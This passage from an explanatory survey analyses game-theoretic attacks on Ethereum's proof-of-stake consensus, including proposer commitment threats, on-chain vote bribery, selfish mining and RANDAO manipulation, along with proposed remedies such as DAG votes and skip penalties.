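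The attack also fails in some equilibria. If at least 41 attesters vote for block 10, no single one of them can change the outcome, and each earns no head reward either way. The paper rules out these equilibria with a stronger threat. The proposer adds that in a later slot of its own, at least two epochs away, it will again exclude everyone who disobeyed. Any given attester has a 1 in 32 chance of voting in the slot just before that one. Obeying therefore earns an extra (1/32) · (7*x*/27) on average, less than 1% of the reward for one vote, even when the attack fails. This makes obeying strictly better in both rows, which eliminates every equilibrium in which the attesters resist.

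A proposer's commitment can also affect several earlier slots. Suppose the proposer of slot 13 wants to replace blocks 9 and 10. It demands that the proposers of slots 11 and 12 build empty blocks on top of block 8, and promises to include in its own block only votes that follow this demand. The attesters of slot 12 depend on the proposer of slot 13 for their head reward, so they will support block 12 only if it meets the demand. The proposer of slot 12 therefore complies, which includes leaving out votes from slot 11 that don't follow the demand. The attesters of slot 11 foresee this and support block 11 only if it meets the demand. The proposer of slot 13 can then include all the transactions that blocks 11 and 12 left out.

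### Attesters with more than one vote at stake

These results assume attesters who each care about a single vote. A staking pool has attesters in every slot. The votes it cast in slot 9 earn their head reward through block 10, so the pool loses that reward if block 10 drops out of the chain. If the pool casts *m* votes per slot, each with a head reward of *r*, it normally earns 2*mr* over the two slots.

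| Outcome | Pool obeys | Pool disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Block 10 drops out | *mr* | 0 |
| Block 10 stays | *mr* | *mr* |

The pool loses half of its head rewards in three of the four cases and all of them in the fourth. It would be better off if nobody had made the threat, but for a pool with fewer than 40 of the 100 attesters, obeying is never worse than disobeying. A larger pool can save block 10 by itself, and the multi-slot version of the attack then fails. Lido, the largest pool, was well below that size when the paper was written.

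The attack works because one player decides which votes count as timely. The paper's remedy, DAG votes, gives that decision to the next slot's attesters. Each attester signs the votes it has seen, and a vote counts as timely once more than half of these attesters have signed it. A later block can include the signatures, so a proposer that leaves out a vote only delays the reward for that vote. Attesters also keep their head reward when the next proposer is offline.

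The paper proves that this rule has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which all rational players follow the protocol. The proof assumes that only one proposer is hostile, that proposers publish on time, that late votes eventually incur a penalty, and that there is no proposer boost. More than half of each committee must also act independently. Keeping the boost at 40 would raise this requirement to 71 of 100 attesters.

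The main improvement is that a lone proposer can no longer make obedience a dominant strategy. Having a good equilibrium is not much of an improvement in itself, since the simple attack also has good equilibria under today's rule. According to the paper, the good equilibrium also survives if slightly less than half of a committee colludes.

### Buying the votes instead

A threat makes the attesters' ordinary rewards depend on obedience, while a bribe offers them additional money. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* by Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), the briber deposits the money in a program on the blockchain, which pays any attester that proves it voted as requested. The deposit is also a commitment, because the briber cannot refuse to pay afterwards.

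Let the briber own a share α of the stake. Of the remaining stake, a fraction β belongs to validators who accept any bribe larger than what the protocol would have paid them. The rest always follow the rules. Someone else publishes a block in slot 1, and the briber is the proposer in slots 2 and 3. In slot 1 it pays attesters to vote for the previous block, so that the new one gets fewer votes. In slot 2 it starts a rival branch and pays for votes on it. When it adds a second block in slot 3, the honest branch has the unbribed votes of two slots, and the rival branch has the other votes of slot 2 plus the boost. The reorg succeeds if

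2(1 − α)(1 − β) ≤ 0.4 + α + (1 − α)β.

Solving this shows that the briber needs at least 53.3% of each committee, counting both its own attesters and the ones it pays. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that the total bribe stays below 0.09 ETH for every combination of α and β that works. In their formula, the cost is proportional to the number of bribed attesters, which gives an upper limit for each stake share if the briber buys only what it needs:

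| Briber's stake | Committee members to bribe | Share of other validators who must accept | Total bribe, at most | Openings per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 51% | 0.044 ETH | 17 |
| 10% | 43% | 48% | 0.039 ETH | 65 |
| 20% | 33% | 42% | 0.030 ETH | 230 |
| 30% | 23% | 33% | 0.021 ETH | 450 |

(An opening is another validator's slot followed by two of the briber's own.)

These amounts are tiny compared with the value of all staked ETH, which people often cite as the cost of attacking Ethereum. They may be underestimates, since the formula covers bribes to one committee and the briber buys votes from two. Doubling the bribe for an operator with 10% of the stake gives 0.078 ETH, slightly more than the average gain of 0.071 ETH from a reorg, so the briber would have to pick blocks with above-average MEV. But if the reorg succeeds, a bribed vote also earns its normal reward, because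 it is then a vote for the right block. An attester confident of success would therefore accept a much smaller bribe.

The larger uncertainty is β, because the paper does not estimate how many validators would accept a bribe. It assumes that profit-seeking validators will watch for bribes and take any that exceeds their lost reward, much as traders already search for MEV automatically. This leaves out the votes a pool would lose in the previous slot and any fall in the price of ETH, which would hurt everyone with a stake. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues also acknowledge that the public visibility of bribes may deter validators. An exchange that runs validators for its customers has more to lose from exposure than an anonymous individual.

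Buying lasting influence is far more expensive than buying one reorg. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues also analyse a contract that pays validators to leave. The briber first commits to a price, and the validators then decide whether to leave, which economists call a Stackelberg game. Raising the largest pool's share of the stake from 23.9% to 33%, enough to threaten finality, would require about 318,000 validators to leave. At 9.23 ETH each, this would cost 2.9 million ETH. The briber loses money unless it can profit from the damage. The price covers the staking income a validator gives up, but the model leaves out what the returned 32 ETH could earn elsewhere, so validators might leave for less. They might also take the money and come back under a new identity.

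### When one operator owns many slots

An operator with many slots can sacrifice a block now to gain several later. If everyone else follows the protocol, only this operator has decisions to make, and the game becomes a Markov decision process. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to a given next state, and a reward for each step. A policy specifies an action for every state.

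Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, look for the policy with the highest long-run average reward per step, Γ. They give each state *s* a value *v*(*s*), which measures how much more the operator can expect to collect from there on than the average would suggest. A policy is optimal if its values satisfy

*v*(*s*) + Γ = max [*q*ₐ(*s*) + Σ *P*ₐ(*s*, *s*′) · *v*(*s*′)],

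where the maximum is over the actions *a*, the sum is over the possible next states *s*′, *q*ₐ(*s*) is the expected immediate reward, and *P*ₐ(*s*, *s*′) is the probability of moving to *s*′. A computer can start from any policy, work out its values, switch to a better action wherever there is one, and repeat until nothing changes. The result is the operator's best response to honest players. If honesty does equally well for operators of every size present, it is a Nash equilibrium.

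Mining games need one more step, because a miner's share of the chain is a ratio rather than a sum of rewards. *Blockchain Mining Games* avoided the problem by proving bounds directly. *Optimal Strategic Mining Against Cryptographic Self-Selection in Proof-of-Stake* (2022) describes a search for the best achievable share. Each round takes a guess at that share and solves a decision process that scores every strategy against the guess. The solution shows whether the guess was too high or too low, so repeated rounds narrow down the answer.

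### Choosing the parent later

*Proof-of-Stake Mining Games with Perfect Randomness* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2021) applies this approach to a proof-of-stake chain that uses Bitcoin's longest-chain rule. In each round, a lottery outside the chain picks one participant with probability equal to its share of the total stake. One strategic participant maximises its share of the blocks in the longest chain, while the others are honest.

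The game differs from selfish mining in Bitcoin only in when a block's parent must be chosen. A Bitcoin miner must choose the parent before searching for the block, but a proof-of-stake block requires no search, so its owner can wait until publication to choose.

Suppose the strategic participant wins rounds 1, 4 and 5, and the others win rounds 2, 3 and 6. A selfish miner in Bitcoin hides block 1 but abandons it once the others publish blocks 2 and 3. It then hides blocks 4 and 5 on top of block 3 and publishes them when block 6 appears. The chain is 2–3–4–5, with two blocks for each side. In the proof-of-stake version, the participant keeps block 1 in reserve. When it wins round 5, it publishes 1–4–5, which is longer than the others' two-block branch. The others then add block 6, and the participant has three of the chain's four blocks. A Bitcoin miner could have achieved this only by mining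 block 4 on the abandoned block 1, without knowing whether it would also find the next block.

| Longest-chain protocol | Size at which deviating starts to pay |
|---|---|
| Proof-of-work | about 32.9% of computing power |
| Proof-of-stake with an outside lottery | between 30.8% and 32.5% of stake |
| Proof-of-stake that draws randomness from its own chain | any size |

The second row is Ferreira and Weinberg's result. They credit the third to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who showed that participants can profit from partly predicting future draws. If someone can build an outside lottery, it would therefore restore nearly all of the protection that proof-of-work provides.

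The lower limit of 30.8% was much harder to prove than the upper one because the strategic participant has so many options. It may even have reason to discard its own blocks from the chain to revive a longer branch with older ones.

The payoff also needs a different justification than in Bitcoin, because proof-of-stake has no mining difficulty that falls when blocks are lost. Ferreira and Weinberg point out that block rewards add to a participant's stake, so a larger share of the blocks leads to more turns later. In their simulation of a million rounds, a deviating participant that started with 32.8% of the coins kept increasing its share.

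None of these thresholds applies directly to Ethereum, where a hidden branch also needs votes. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* shows how an operator could obtain them with a threat. Suppose it owns slots 2, 5 and 6 in a stretch of six. It tells the attesters of slots 1, 4 and 5, who need its blocks for their head rewards, to withhold their votes and cast them later for its hidden branch. When it reveals the branch in slot 6, the votes from slots 4 and 5 and the boost give it a weight of 240. The public branch has 200, from the votes of slots 2 and 3. The votes from slot 1 go to the common ancestor and help neither branch. This attack works on pools of any size, but the operator needs at least half of the slots in the stretch.

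### Tilting the lottery

Ethereum chooses its proposers using a random value called RANDAO, which the chain itself produces. Each block mixes in a number derived from its proposer's signature. Nobody else can predict this number, and the proposer cannot alter it. The proposer can only choose whether to publish the block or skip its turn. The value at the end of an epoch determines the proposers of the epoch after next. An operator that owns the last *k* slots of an epoch can therefore compute 2^*k* possible draws in advance and pick one, though it may have to give up some of its blocks to get it.

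An operator with 10% of the stake can expect 3.2 of the 32 slots in the new draw. If it owns only the last slot before the draw, it can publish and earn one block, or skip, which forfeits that block but leads to a different draw. If all blocks are worth the same, it gains by skipping when the second draw gives it at least two more slots than the first. This happens 26% of the time, and having the choice is worth 0.52 slots on average. About 9% of epochs end with exactly one of its slots, so these cases alone bring it 1.5% more slots.

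The optimal policy also uses longer runs of final slots, and it values draws that will let the operator manipulate the next lottery too. Alpturer and Weinberg computed the following gains, counting only blocks that the operator actually publishes:

| Stake | Share of slots with optimal manipulation | Increase over honest play |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.048% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 3.4% |
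| 25% | 26.02% | 4.1% |

There is no stake threshold, because even the smallest operator gains a little whenever it owns the final slot of an epoch and the alternative draw is good enough. The gains are modest, though. An operator with 10% of the stake would get about 14 extra slots a day on top of its usual 720. Earlier work found that an operator with 25% would gain 2.99% from a simpler strategy that looks only one step ahead and manipulates only the last slot of an epoch.

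The calculation assumes that all blocks are equally valuable. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* drops this assumption and finds that manipulation then pays more. One reason is that part of a skipped block's value passes to the next proposer. If the operator in the example also owns the next slot and recovers 40% of the skipped block's value, it loses only 0.6 of a block's value by skipping. It then gains whenever the alternative draw is better by at least one slot, which raises the share of cases in which it gains from 26% to 42%.

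MEV that requires several blocks in a row has a similar effect. A trader who controls consecutive blocks can hold a price at a false level long enough to force other people's loans into liquidation. The prospect of such MEV gives an operator more reason to pick a draw that contains a run of its own slots. The paper calls its models of this stylised, because there is little sign of systematic multi-block MEV on Ethereum today. It also assumes that the operator ignores the value of the particular block it would skip, which leaves out a further source of profit. Later work on uniform rewards adds the option of forking out other proposers' blocks.

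An operator with no use for a particular draw could sell the choice to publish or skip. In a third contract by Soóki-Tóth and colleagues, other validators bid on the two options, and the owner of the final slots carries out the one with the highest total bid.

Longer epochs reduce the gains under all the reward models in the MEV paper, because the final slots are then a smaller share of the epoch. Penalties for skipped slots can go further and make honest play optimal to within a small margin. The paper's penalty is higher towards the end of the epoch and for several misses in a row. It would also apply to an operator whose connection failed in one of those slots.
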